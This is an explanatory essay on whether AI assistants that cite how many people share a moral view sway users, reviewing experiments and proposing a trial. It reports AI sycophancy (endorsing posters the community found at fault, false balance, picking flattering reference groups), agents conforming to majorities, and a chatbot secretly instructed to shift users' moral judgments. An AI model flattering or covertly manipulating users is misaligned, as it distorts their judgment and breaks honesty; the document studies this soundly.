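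Nobody seems to have tested directly whether assistants choose groups this way, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with 100% of messages on one side of the cats-or-dogs question and 95% on the other. On vegetarianism, it agreed with 85% on one side and none on the other. A model that agrees with both cat lovers and dog lovers might also tell each group that most people share its preference, but this test didn't involve opinion figures.

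*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted four small models to the opinions of 13 American demographic groups, then gave them Reddit posts by people the forum had found at fault. The adaptation changed how much the models flattered these posters, but the changes differed by group and type of flattery. Making an assistant represent a group more faithfully may therefore unintentionally change how it treats users, though the researchers chose which group each model represented.

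An assistant could also flatter a user whose view few people share by describing opinion as evenly divided. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) calls this false balance the natural form of flattery on questions with a scientific consensus, and notes that earlier researchers had not measured it systematically.

This kind of flattery is hard to recognize in a single answer, because the user's own group may also be the most relevant one. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that people disagree about when a model's mirroring of a user's worldview becomes excessive. A clearer sign would be the assistant choosing a different group when only the user's opinion changes.

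### AI agents follow majorities too

An assistant that looks up what others think may also change its own answer. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of AI agents a choice between two options with no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with a random option. Then, one at a time, agents saw everyone else's current choices and chose again. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing an option roughly followed this curve:

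P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents who favor the option minus the share who don't, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0, the agent chooses at random. For a split of 62 to 38, m is 0.24. If β is 1, an agent picks the majority's option about 62% of the time, so the split stays roughly the same. If β is 3.75, a value that fits the behavior of GPT-4 Turbo, an agent picks it about 86% of the time, and the majority grows quickly. Groups of 50 agents using GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in every simulation.

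Joining the majority is sensible when the options are arbitrary and the only aim is to agree, as with which side of the road to drive on. But Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two preprints suggest models can also conform to wrong answers and unsafe values.

Other researchers have confirmed the tendency to conform and found some limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reproduced the curve and found that agents always followed a majority of 75 to 25, while narrow majorities had less influence in large groups. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), all six frontier models conformed when told of a consensus on a word, but mostly when they might have chosen that word anyway or one close to it in meaning. They almost never adopted a word with a very different meaning.

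These experiments used arbitrary options and words, so they can't show how far an assistant's moral verdicts would shift. But if an assistant finds the 62% figure and then says it also thinks the hiding was wrong, the user may count this as a second opinion, even though the figure partly influenced it. A panel of simulated respondents who can see one another's answers would have the same problem, and a split of 62 to 38 could become near unanimity.

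## What changes when an AI is the messenger

Participants in the Reddit experiment saw the split in opinion on a survey page. The user with the hidden inheritance would hear the 62% figure from an AI assistant in conversation. The assistant may also give its own verdict, argue for it or try to please the user, and any of these could change how much the figure influences the user. No published trial seems to have isolated the effect of an assistant reporting such a figure, so the closest evidence comes from experiments on AI moral advice.

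### Advice from a chatbot

Three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people would follow its moral advice (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They had asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and had got answers both for and against. They then showed Americans one of these answers next to a trolley dilemma. In one version, someone can throw a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead of five. In the other, someone can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop it. The researchers attributed half the answers to ChatGPT and half to a "moral advisor".

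People's judgments differed according to the advice they saw, and by almost the same amount whichever advisor was named. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how far either answer moved people from what they would have thought alone. The analysis also covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. People who forgot the advice had probably paid less attention to it, so the effect on everyone who saw it may have been smaller.

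80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, but only 67% thought the others would have. Many of the 80% may have been right, since the advice could have matched what they already thought. But when participants said what they would have judged without the advice, their answers still differed according to which advice they had received. The advice was randomly assigned, so the groups should have given similar answers if people could discount its influence. A user's statement that the 62% made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

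Later research has found limits to this influence. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a study of 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's, but it had no effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, while trust in AI made no difference.

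An assistant may also pass on majority opinion without giving a figure. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes an experiment that compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. Appiah credited its persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Russo and colleagues similarly concluded that models giving moral advice tend to approximate majority opinion rather than reflect the diversity of people's views. An assistant that states the figure at least shows the user that others disagree.

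### Whether the reasons matter

If people follow an AI's advice because of its arguments, a bare count of how many others agree should influence them less than advice does. Krügel and colleagues tested that premise with 1,269 people in *Justification optional* (2026). Participants saw a recommendation about a sacrificial dilemma from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, with or without a short argument. They accepted the advice no more readily when it included an argument, whichever source it came from. People may accept a recommendation first and find reasons for it afterwards.

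*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK on more ordinary dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. Participants used a 100-point slider to say whether the person should choose the selfish or the unselfish option.

In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but some participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read unselfish advice. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice had a similar influence whichever source they thought it came from.

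In the second, 490 people responded to a dilemma, chatted with an assistant called AdviceAI, and responded again after seeing its advice on the dilemma. The researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless to half of them during the chat. It told one person, whose teammates weren't doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and put at least three kinds of potted plants in the workspace. The participants who got the useless chat thought much less of AdviceAI, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

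In the third, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones:

- With no reasons, answers moved about 7 points towards the recommendation. This version only restated the story after the recommendation, to match the length of the others.
- With good reasons, they moved about 10 points, judging by the published averages. The difference from the group that saw no reasons could be due to chance.
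- With absurd reasons, such as a prediction by "mythical fortune-telling squirrels", they moved about 7 points *away* from the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this reversal in advance.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation as long as it "seems good enough", checking it for obvious faults but not weighing its reasons. Participants who saw good reasons said the reasons made them rethink more, but they didn't clearly change their judgments more than participants who saw none.

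Another explanation is that people supplied the reasons themselves. The version without reasons mentioned both prices, and it is easy to see why a seller might prefer $300 to $200. The recommendation might have led people to give more weight to a reason they already knew, so stating that reason would add little. Showing 62% without reasons could work the same way if it reminds the user that the partner relies on the shared budget. It would be less likely to help if the user had never thought of the reason.

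### Why one experiment disagrees

The AI's reasons did seem to matter in a Moscow experiment. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 trolley-style dilemmas. A control group answered on their own. A second group first heard the answers of people on a video call who were secretly working with the researchers. The other two groups heard a robotic voice they believed was an autonomous AI. For one group it gave only its answers, and for the other it added a sentence or two about ethical principles. In 12 of the dilemmas, the people on the call or the AI chose an option most people would reject.

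The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. In interviews, people who heard only answers called the AI a "soulless machine" or thought it needed more training. People who heard its reasons often credited it with knowing about ethics.

But the researchers' measure of conformity is puzzling. They scored each group by how far its answers were from the control group's, and counted a *smaller* distance as more conformity. The AI and the human group had mostly given answers that the control group rejected, so people who followed them should have ended up further from the control group. The scores were 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for bare answers. If these are distances from the control group, as described, they would mean that bare answers had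 the most influence. The interviews suggest that the researchers interpreted the scores correctly but described the measure wrongly, though I wouldn't rely heavily on the result.

The Moscow experiment was also much smaller, with about 41 people in each group compared with about 220 in the third British experiment. The two experiments also measured different things, since the Moscow participants answered each dilemma once, after hearing the AI, while the British participants answered before and after.

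If the Moscow result is real, the difference in what the AI recommended could explain it. Many people would defend taking a better offer for a laptop. But an AI that repeatedly recommends things most people find wrong looks broken, and an argument can make it look thoughtful instead. Both results would then fit the idea that people check advice for signs of error. An opinion figure might need no reasons when the majority's view seems sensible, but users might dismiss a surprising figure as an error unless the assistant explains it.

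The Moscow experiment also compared what people said aloud with what they wrote down. In the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the AI that gave only answers. People apparently went along with the other callers to avoid disapproval but felt little need to please the AI. This suggests that if an assistant's figure changes what a user says, the user probably means it.

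### Groups of AI agents

An assistant could also ask several other models for their verdicts and present them as a group. Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, tested whether a group of AI characters pressures people as a human group does. Participants first read 20 short stories about people, such as a woman who gets a job because her father is friends with the boss, and privately judged whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. They later judged the same stories again after a group of three had given the opposite answers.

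| Group | Participants | Judgments that changed to match the group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same room | 103 students in Poland | 43% |
| Virtual characters supposedly controlled by people | 70 students in Britain | 30% |
| Virtual characters supposedly controlled by AI | 68 students in Britain | 26% |

The difference between the two kinds of virtual character could be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from almost zero to about nine percentage points. The larger gap between real people and virtual characters comes from separate experiments in different countries, so it is harder to interpret.

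These percentages probably overstate conformity. No group judged the stories twice without seeing other answers. Because the others always contradicted a participant's first answer, every spontaneous change of mind counted as conformity. In Rehren's research, up to 14% of judgments about trolley-style dilemmas reversed within a week without any pressure. A similar rate here would account for about half of the 26%.

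Other research is mixed on whether people treat agreement among AI agents as evidence. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their opinions soonest and most when they faced a majority of agents, mainly on informative tasks. When the agents gradually came to agree, it could feel like growing evidence even though nobody had added information. A figure that rises from 62% to 64% between two conversations might have the same effect. However, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a study suggesting that people regard AI agents as a search tool and don't see their agreement as a sign of reliability.

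### Flattering advice

Assistants also tend to agree with the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole where the community had found the poster at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, so current assistants may behave differently.

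Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined having done something that Reddit users had condemned, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized their actions. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

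| Experiment | Belief in being right, endorsed compared with criticized | Willingness to repair, endorsed compared with criticized |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as AI or human | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

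Neither a warmer tone nor a human label changed these effects much. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had received AI replies critical of their behavior, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing replies. Yet people rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice.

No group received a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's confidence. The researchers had found that people often read "neutral" replies as agreement. Opinion figures could have the same problem. A user who hopes to hear that the secret was fine may take "62% say yes and 38% say no" to mean that either answer is acceptable.

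### Whether a figure could counter flattery

A truthful figure might make flattery less convincing. An assistant that has just told the user that 62% of people think the hiding was wrong can't easily add that anyone would have done the same. These experiments didn't test this, because although the critical replies in the imagined conflicts agreed with the Reddit majority, participants didn't know what the majority thought.

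Suppose the user starts out 75% confident that the secret was fine, and flattery raises this to 90%. If other people's errors are correlated, as in the earlier example, the 62% figure should lower the user's confidence only to about 85%. A user who weighed the figure correctly would therefore still be more confident than before the conversation. If the figure instead brought the user back to 75%, they would have overreacted to it, and the overreaction would hide the effect of the flattery.

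Showing users how many people agree with them would probably help most when nearly everyone disagrees, because the figure leaves less room for a flattering interpretation. With a closer split, an assistant could still flatter the user with a true statement such as "more than a third of people are on your side".

Figures also leave out the other person's point of view, which seems important in these experiments. The flattering replies were less likely to mention it, which may partly explain why people became less willing to apologize. The assistant could ask how the partner would feel about having turned down a holiday the couple could easily have afforded. That seems a more direct remedy than a percentage, because it gives the user a reason to reconsider.

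### Other ways to answer

Instead of only showing how many others agree, an assistant could lay out reasons for each side, combine those reasons with the number, ask for the user's view first, or tell the user that it disagrees. Researchers have tested something close to each of these, but not in a single experiment that would allow a fair comparison.

Krügel and colleagues recommended that chatbots ideally give arguments for both sides, along with a caveat, but they didn't test this. The closest test is Govers and colleagues' experiment on political discussions, which included AI-written summaries of the arguments. Giving reasons for only one side is riskier. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

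Giving reasons with the figure may not stop it from swaying users. In the same experiment, percentages increased conformity even when shown with people's comments, and in the second Duke experiment, counts shown with reasons also swayed people. A link to the survey might help in a different way, because *Is That Clear?* also cites a finding that people reject more of an AI's wrong answers when it shows its sources.

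Users could decide what they think before seeing how many others agree. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists deciding before seeing an AI's answer among the ways researchers have tried to prevent overreliance. A user who has already reached a verdict can treat the figure as a reason to revise it, which the moderate position on moral deference allows. But deciding first doesn't prevent influence, since participants in the second and third British experiments had also answered beforehand and were still influenced. If the user shares the verdict, the assistant may also flatter them by choosing a reference population that supports it. The user could avoid this by keeping the verdict private.

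*Disagreement with the user.* *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that assistants should make disagreement visible and change their position only for good reasons, not because a user insists. The paper illustrates the problem with a small test of two models but doesn't study the effect on users. The live chats about real conflicts come closest to testing that effect, since the AI criticized half of the participants.

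Disagreement can strongly influence people's judgments. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after reading an AI's counterarguments. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that people were much less likely to stick with a choice when advice opposed it, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. The effects may also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgments. Their judgments shifted, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. A control chatbot had no such effect. Participants didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

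| Answer | Closest test | Did an AI take part? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | Chen and colleagues, Reddit dilemmas | No | 15.9% of judgments weakened, compared with 5.3% in the control arm |
| Reasons for each side | Govers and colleagues, summaries of arguments | Yes, but only as a writer | Readers changed their views less in polarized discussions |
| Reasons with the figure | Govers and colleagues, comments with percentages | No | More conformity than with comments alone |
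| User's view first | Landes and colleagues, second and third experiments | Yes | People still moved towards advice that seemed reasonable |
| Disagreement with the user | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Yes | People were less sure they were right and more willing to repair the conflict than after flattery |

On this evidence, the most promising order is probably to let users reach a verdict first, then show them reasons for each side, and only then show the figure with its source and reference population. But users might not like this order. *Is That Clear?* notes that prompts to think harder can reduce overreliance on AI but get worse ratings from users, much as people preferred the flattering replies. A company that chose between these answers by user ratings could easily pick one that helps users' judgment less.

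## How to test an assistant for this effect

User ratings can't show whether a figure for how many others agree helped anyone judge, since people also gave high ratings to flattery. A better test would measure how people's judgments change and how they reach them. It could borrow from two large tests of how AI conversations change people's minds, though neither was about such figures.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

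Testing an assistant's influence requires a standard for what counts as good influence. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took theirs from deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. If talking to an assistant shifts opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll does, Hewitt and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that the assistant's influence is benign. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which policies are right.

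The researchers took 65 policy proposals, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots, from four American deliberative polls. They then asked 4,088 people in the US for their views on the proposals for one topic, before and after a chat with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest chatted about travel as a control group.

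About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points out of 10 on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, though some of this is probably ordinary wavering. Average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, but it did not in the control group. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

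The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but didn't narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may be the reason, but they didn't test this.

This standard is hard to use for opinion figures mainly because deliberation is itself a form of social influence. People in a small group learn what the others think as well as why, and some may change their answers to fit in. If six of the ten people at a table think hiding an inheritance is wrong, the group might drift towards "wrong" for the same reason as a user who reads "62%". An assistant that only caused conformity could then match the deliberative poll quite well. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people in these polls change their minds mainly because they recognize good reasons. That may be true, but comparing opinions before and after deliberation can't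 confirm it.

The comparison also uses the average shift on each proposal, which can hide large differences between users. And it can't be made for topics that deliberative polls haven't covered, such as secrets between partners.

### Tactics and effects

Google DeepMind ran the other large test, on its own model Gemini 3 Pro. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India either talk to the model or read information cards about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The researchers measured how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, including pressure to conform, and separately measured how much people were swayed.

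In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of the tactics in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet people's beliefs and actions often changed about as much in both cases. Counting how often an assistant mentions majorities would therefore be a poor test of how much those mentions affect users.

A trial of opinion figures would also benefit from recording both actions and opinions and from comparing countries, as Akbulut and colleagues did. The actions they recorded included whether people signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus. Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an assistant that passes a test in one country may fail it in another.

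### The weight people give to advice

Psychologists who study advice have a simple measure of influence. A person makes an initial estimate, receives advice and makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a user rates the wrongness of the secret at 40 out of 100. The assistant says it would rate it at 70, and the user changes their rating to 49. The weight of advice is (49 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.3, so the user moved 30% of the way to the assistant's rating. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

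An average weight of 0.3 can mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopted it and the rest ignored it. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that such averages often hide a mixture of people who compromise and people who pick one side. A trial should therefore report the full distribution of weights. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, because the formula then divides by zero.

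A more serious problem is that weight of advice treats an opinion figure as a recommended answer. "62% say yes" reports how many people agree, not how confident the user should be that the secret was wrong. In the earlier example with correlated errors, the figure justified moving from 25% to about 34%, a weight of 0.24, and from 45% to about 56%, a weight of 0.65. A user who starts at 70% should rise to about 78%, because most people agree with them. The formula gives this user a weight of about −1 for moving away from 62%, even though they used the evidence correctly. Weight of advice is a good measure of how far users follow an assistant's own verdict, but testing opinion figures requires a different method.

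### A proposed trial

The following trial is this reference's own proposal, not a published protocol, and all its example results are hypothetical. Each participant would go through four steps:

1. They read one dilemma, such as the hidden inheritance. They record a verdict, their reasons, and their confidence from 0 (certain that it wasn't wrong) to 100 (certain that it was). They also guess how many people would call it wrong.
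2. They discuss the dilemma with the assistant for about ten minutes.
3. They answer the same questions again, then judge several altered versions of the case.
4. Two weeks later, they answer once more without another look at the figure.

A computer would randomly assign each participant to one of five arms, which differ only in the conversation:

| Arm | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| No social information | Discusses the case and asks questions, but gives no figures and no arguments |
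| Figure only | Also states how many people in a named group call the act wrong |
| Reasons only | Gives the two strongest reasons on each side, without counts |
| Figure and reasons | Gives both |
| Figure after the user's own reasons | Asks the user to make the best case for each side, then gives the figure |

Every user writes down some reasons at the start, so the last arm tests whether thinking harder about *both* sides makes users less likely to rely on the figure instead of their own judgment.

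The other four arms let researchers separate the effect of the figure from the effect of the reasons. If the figure shifts people's confidence by six points on its own but by only two when they also see the reasons, most of its influence depended on people not seeing the reasons. Venerina and colleagues compared an AI's bare answers with answers plus reasons, but they had no arm that gave reasons alone, so they couldn't tell what effect the reasons would have had by themselves.

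Participants in the no-information arm also need a conversation, because talking to an AI can change people's opinions even if it doesn't tell them how many others agree. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, people's opinions shifted even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. People who had no such conversation gave nearly the same answers when asked twice (a correlation of 0.94). If the no-information arm just waited for ten minutes, researchers would attribute the effect of the conversation to the agreement figure.

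The assistant may not always follow the instructions for its arm. For example, it might tell someone in the reasons-only arm that "most people would understand". The researchers should read a sample of the conversations and report how often this happens. They shouldn't drop the affected participants, because people who prompt such remarks may differ from the other participants.

To cover users who ask before they have made up their minds, an extra group could skip the first questionnaire and go straight to the conversation, with or without the figure. If the figure affects this group's final answers more than everyone else's, the main trial underestimates its effect on undecided users.

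### Varying the displayed share without lying

To measure how the size of a majority affects people, researchers have to show different percentages to different participants. Many have invented the percentages, as Hennig and colleagues did for their trolley dilemmas, but that is a poor way to test an assistant that is supposed to be truthful.

The share still has to vary at random, because comparing people who expect different majorities can be misleading, as Frey and Meier (2004) showed in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*. At the University of Zurich, students who expected more of their peers to donate to two student funds were more likely to donate themselves. Going by that pattern, raising the expected share from 46% to 64% would raise donations by about 11.5 percentage points. But when the university told random groups of students one number or the other, the difference was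 only 4.6 points, after adjusting for past donations. Much of the original pattern probably came from the false consensus effect.

Both numbers were true. The 64% came from a recent semester, and the 46% was the average over ten years. A trial of opinion figures could likewise use true figures from different groups of people. In the earlier example, half the participants would see the 80% from people who pool their money, and the other half would see the 44% from people who keep separate accounts. Each participant would be told which group the figure came from.

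This avoids deception but has a confound, because the two halves see different groups as well as different numbers. A participant with a joint account may take the 80% seriously because it describes people like them, and might have ignored the same number from people with separate accounts. Frey and Meier's design has a milder form of this problem, since the higher figure was also the more recent one.

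There are at least three ways to reduce the confound:

- *Use many dilemmas.* People who pool their money may be harsher about a secret inheritance but more lenient about a partner who quits a job to study. If each group has the higher share in about half of the dilemmas, a general tendency to trust one group will mostly cancel out. A tendency to trust it only on certain subjects won't.
- *Name the group without its answer.* Some participants could learn that researchers surveyed people who pool their money, but not what those people said. This would show whether the mention of the group affects anyone by itself.
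- *Draw small random samples from one survey.* If 62% of a large survey condemn the secret, a random 20 of its respondents will usually include between eight and 17 who do. Each participant could see the true result for a different 20 people, so the share would vary by chance while the population stayed the same.

The third method removes the confound altogether, but it needs more participants because the displayed shares are closer together. Detecting the effect would take about 1,460 people with samples of 20, compared with about 530 with figures of 44% and 80%. These estimates assume that a ten-point increase in the displayed share raises support by 1.35 points, the average for the three policies in the earlier experiment with random poll figures, and that changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points. Participants may also give a sample of 20 less weight than a proper survey.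 They should see the full result after the trial.

I would run the main trial with named groups across many dilemmas and use small samples as a check. If the two methods give similar results, the groups' names probably don't matter much.

### What to measure

No single number can distinguish a user who has learned something from one who has given in. The trial would therefore have six outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Hypothetical result |
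|---|---|---|
| Shift per ten points of displayed share | Difference in final confidence between people who saw different shares, divided by the gap between the shares | People who saw 80% end 5.4 points higher than people who saw 44%, which is 1.5 points per ten |
| Loss of minority views | Extra weakening among people in the minority, minus extra weakening among people in the majority | 15 extra points in the minority and 4 in the majority, a difference of 11 |
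| Sensitivity to relevant changes | How far ratings move when a morally important fact changes | 25 points without the figure, 10 points with it |
| Number and quality of reasons | Ratings by people who don't know the participant's arm | One new reason per person in the reasons-only arm, none in the figure-only arm |
| Accuracy about others' views | Error in guesses about the share, before and after | Average error falls from 25 points to 8 |
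| Persistence | Share of the immediate shift that remains after two weeks | 3 of 6 points, or half |

"Extra" weakening means the rate of weakening in the figure arm minus the rate in the no-information arm. The published Reddit results don't include the no-information rate separately for minorities and majorities. Researchers could get it by having the computer assign a figure to everyone in that arm without displaying it, then sorting those participants into a majority and a minority in the same way as everyone else.

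The most informative outcome is probably whether ratings change when morally relevant details change. In one altered version of the inheritance case, the partner has taken a second job to cover the rent. In another, the couple had agreed never to discuss family money. Someone weighing reasons should judge the secret more harshly in the first version and less harshly in the second, while someone who adopted "wrong" because 62% of people said so has less reason to treat the versions differently. The versions need to push ratings in both directions, since someone already at 95 can't go much higher. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the bank, would show how much ratings vary without a relevant change.

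The researchers would have to choose changes that people on both sides consider relevant, and they could check this with a separate survey. Otherwise the test would favor people who share the researchers' moral views.

The raters should count only reasons about the case itself. "Most people think it was wrong" would go in a separate category, as would any reason the participant copied from the assistant. A language model could do much of the sorting if people checked its work. Akbulut and colleagues checked their model's work on 499 conversation turns, using 5,401 annotations from crowdworkers.

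The trial should also measure something closer to behavior. For example, participants could write a message to a friend who has hidden an inheritance and is wondering what to do. Some people may keep their private verdict but become more or less willing to say it.

### Learning, deference and correction

The same change of verdict can have different causes, so the outcomes have to be read together:

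| Outcome | Learning | Deference | Helpful correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | May move towards or away from the majority | Moves with the displayed share | Mostly stays the same |
| Relevant changes to the case | Matter at least as much as before | Matter less | Matter as much as before |
| Reasons | New and specific to the case | Few new ones, or "most people think so" | Mostly the same |
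| Guesses about others | May improve | Improve | Improve most among people who were badly wrong |
| Message to a friend | Includes the new reasons | Repeats the majority's verdict | Expresses a view the person had been keeping to themselves |

Persistence isn't in the table because it doesn't separate the three. A person who defers to a majority may still hold the view two weeks later, and a person who learned something may forget it. But a shift that disappears within minutes or days suggests that the person never really adopted the view.

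The reasons people give can also mislead, because someone might follow the figure first and then look for arguments to support it, which would look like learning. Randomly varying the displayed share helps detect this. Suppose people who saw 80% give good reasons for "wrong", while people who saw 44% give equally good reasons for "not wrong". They would then be looking for reasons that fit the figure, which is better than not thinking at all but isn't an impartial review of the case. The arm with both the figure and the reasons gives a stricter test, because everyone in it sees the same arguments. If verdicts there still depend on the displayed share, the figure has an influence that the arguments don't explain.

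Helpful correction is the hardest pattern to identify from verdicts, because the people it helps may not change theirs. A participant who already thought the secret was wrong, but guessed that only 30% of people would agree, might give the same verdict after seeing that 62% agree, and then write a much franker message. A correction could also change the verdict of someone who had relied on an imagined majority, and the initial guess helps identify such people.

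### How many participants

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. By convention, researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists and want at least an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting one that does. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of judgments that weaken in two arms, and each person makes one judgment, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly:

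n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. The first two rows below use the rates of weakening that Chen and colleagues found.

| Difference to detect | People per arm | People in five arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% against 15.9% (no figure against a figure) | about 130 | about 650 |
| 15.9% against 12.1% (a figure alone against a figure with each side's certainty) | about 1,300 | about 6,500 |
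| 25% against 35.6% (the first difference again, with more wavering) | about 290 | about 1,450 |

Testing whether a figure has any effect therefore takes fairly few resources, but testing which presentation has less effect takes about ten times as many. The second test is more useful to a company that has already decided to show figures. Chen and colleagues didn't test arms with reasons, so the 3.8-point difference is only a guide to how much the effects of two presentations might differ.

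The last row is a guess about the answers after two weeks. Nearly half of the ratings in Rehren's study changed within one week without any influence, so perhaps a quarter of judgments would weaken in every arm. These changes would make the same 10.6-point effect harder to detect.

Several other things raise the numbers:

- If a quarter of participants don't return after two weeks, the researchers need to start with about 1,730 people per arm to finish with 1,300.
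- Testing every pair of the five arms means ten comparisons, and a standard correction for this raises the 1,300 to about 2,200. It is better to choose one or two main comparisons in advance.
- Comparing the effect on minorities with the effect on majorities takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect on everyone.

Each participant should get only one dilemma. Using several per person could save money, but after the first one, participants would know that they were going to see how many others agree. They might then answer the next dilemma more casually because they expect to revise their answer. Different participants should get different dilemmas, because a result based on a single story about an inheritance may not apply to other dilemmas.

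### Participants who guess the purpose

A person who gives a verdict, sees what percentage of others agree and has to answer again may change their answer because they think the researchers want them to. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Haaland, König and colleagues (2024), in *Information Experiments*, report that such effects seem limited in online surveys on some subjects but can matter on sensitive ones, where people may want to please the researcher. Moral dilemmas could well be a sensitive subject.

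Their review describes several ways to deal with participants' wish to please the researchers. One is to tell a random group what the researchers supposedly expect. If showing the agreement figure shifts answers by six points, and adding "we expect people to move towards the majority" shifts them by one more, an unspoken wish to please probably explains little of the six-point shift. Another is to bury the figure among other information, such as the law on inheritances in a marriage. Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about.

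The follow-up after two weeks could look like an unrelated survey, with a different layout and consent form. People who don't connect it with the original study have no reason to keep trying to please the researchers. But hiding the connection is a form of deception, which the trial otherwise avoids. A reasonable compromise is to ask people at the start whether researchers may send them further surveys, without saying what these will be about, and to explain everything afterwards.

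A number can also influence answers whether or not it describes other people's opinions. Someone who has just read "62%" may put their confidence near 62 because the number is still in their head. To check for this, the assistant could mention an irrelevant 62 to some participants, such as the grandmother's age when she wrote her will. Participants should also answer in words, from "clearly fine" to "clearly wrong", since a number is less likely to affect a verbal scale.

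### Simulated users

Recruiting 6,500 people takes time and money, so developers may want to use language models in place of participants. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing much as real people did (a correlation of 0.7). This is some evidence for using simulated users, but it doesn't show that they would change their moral judgments as real people do.

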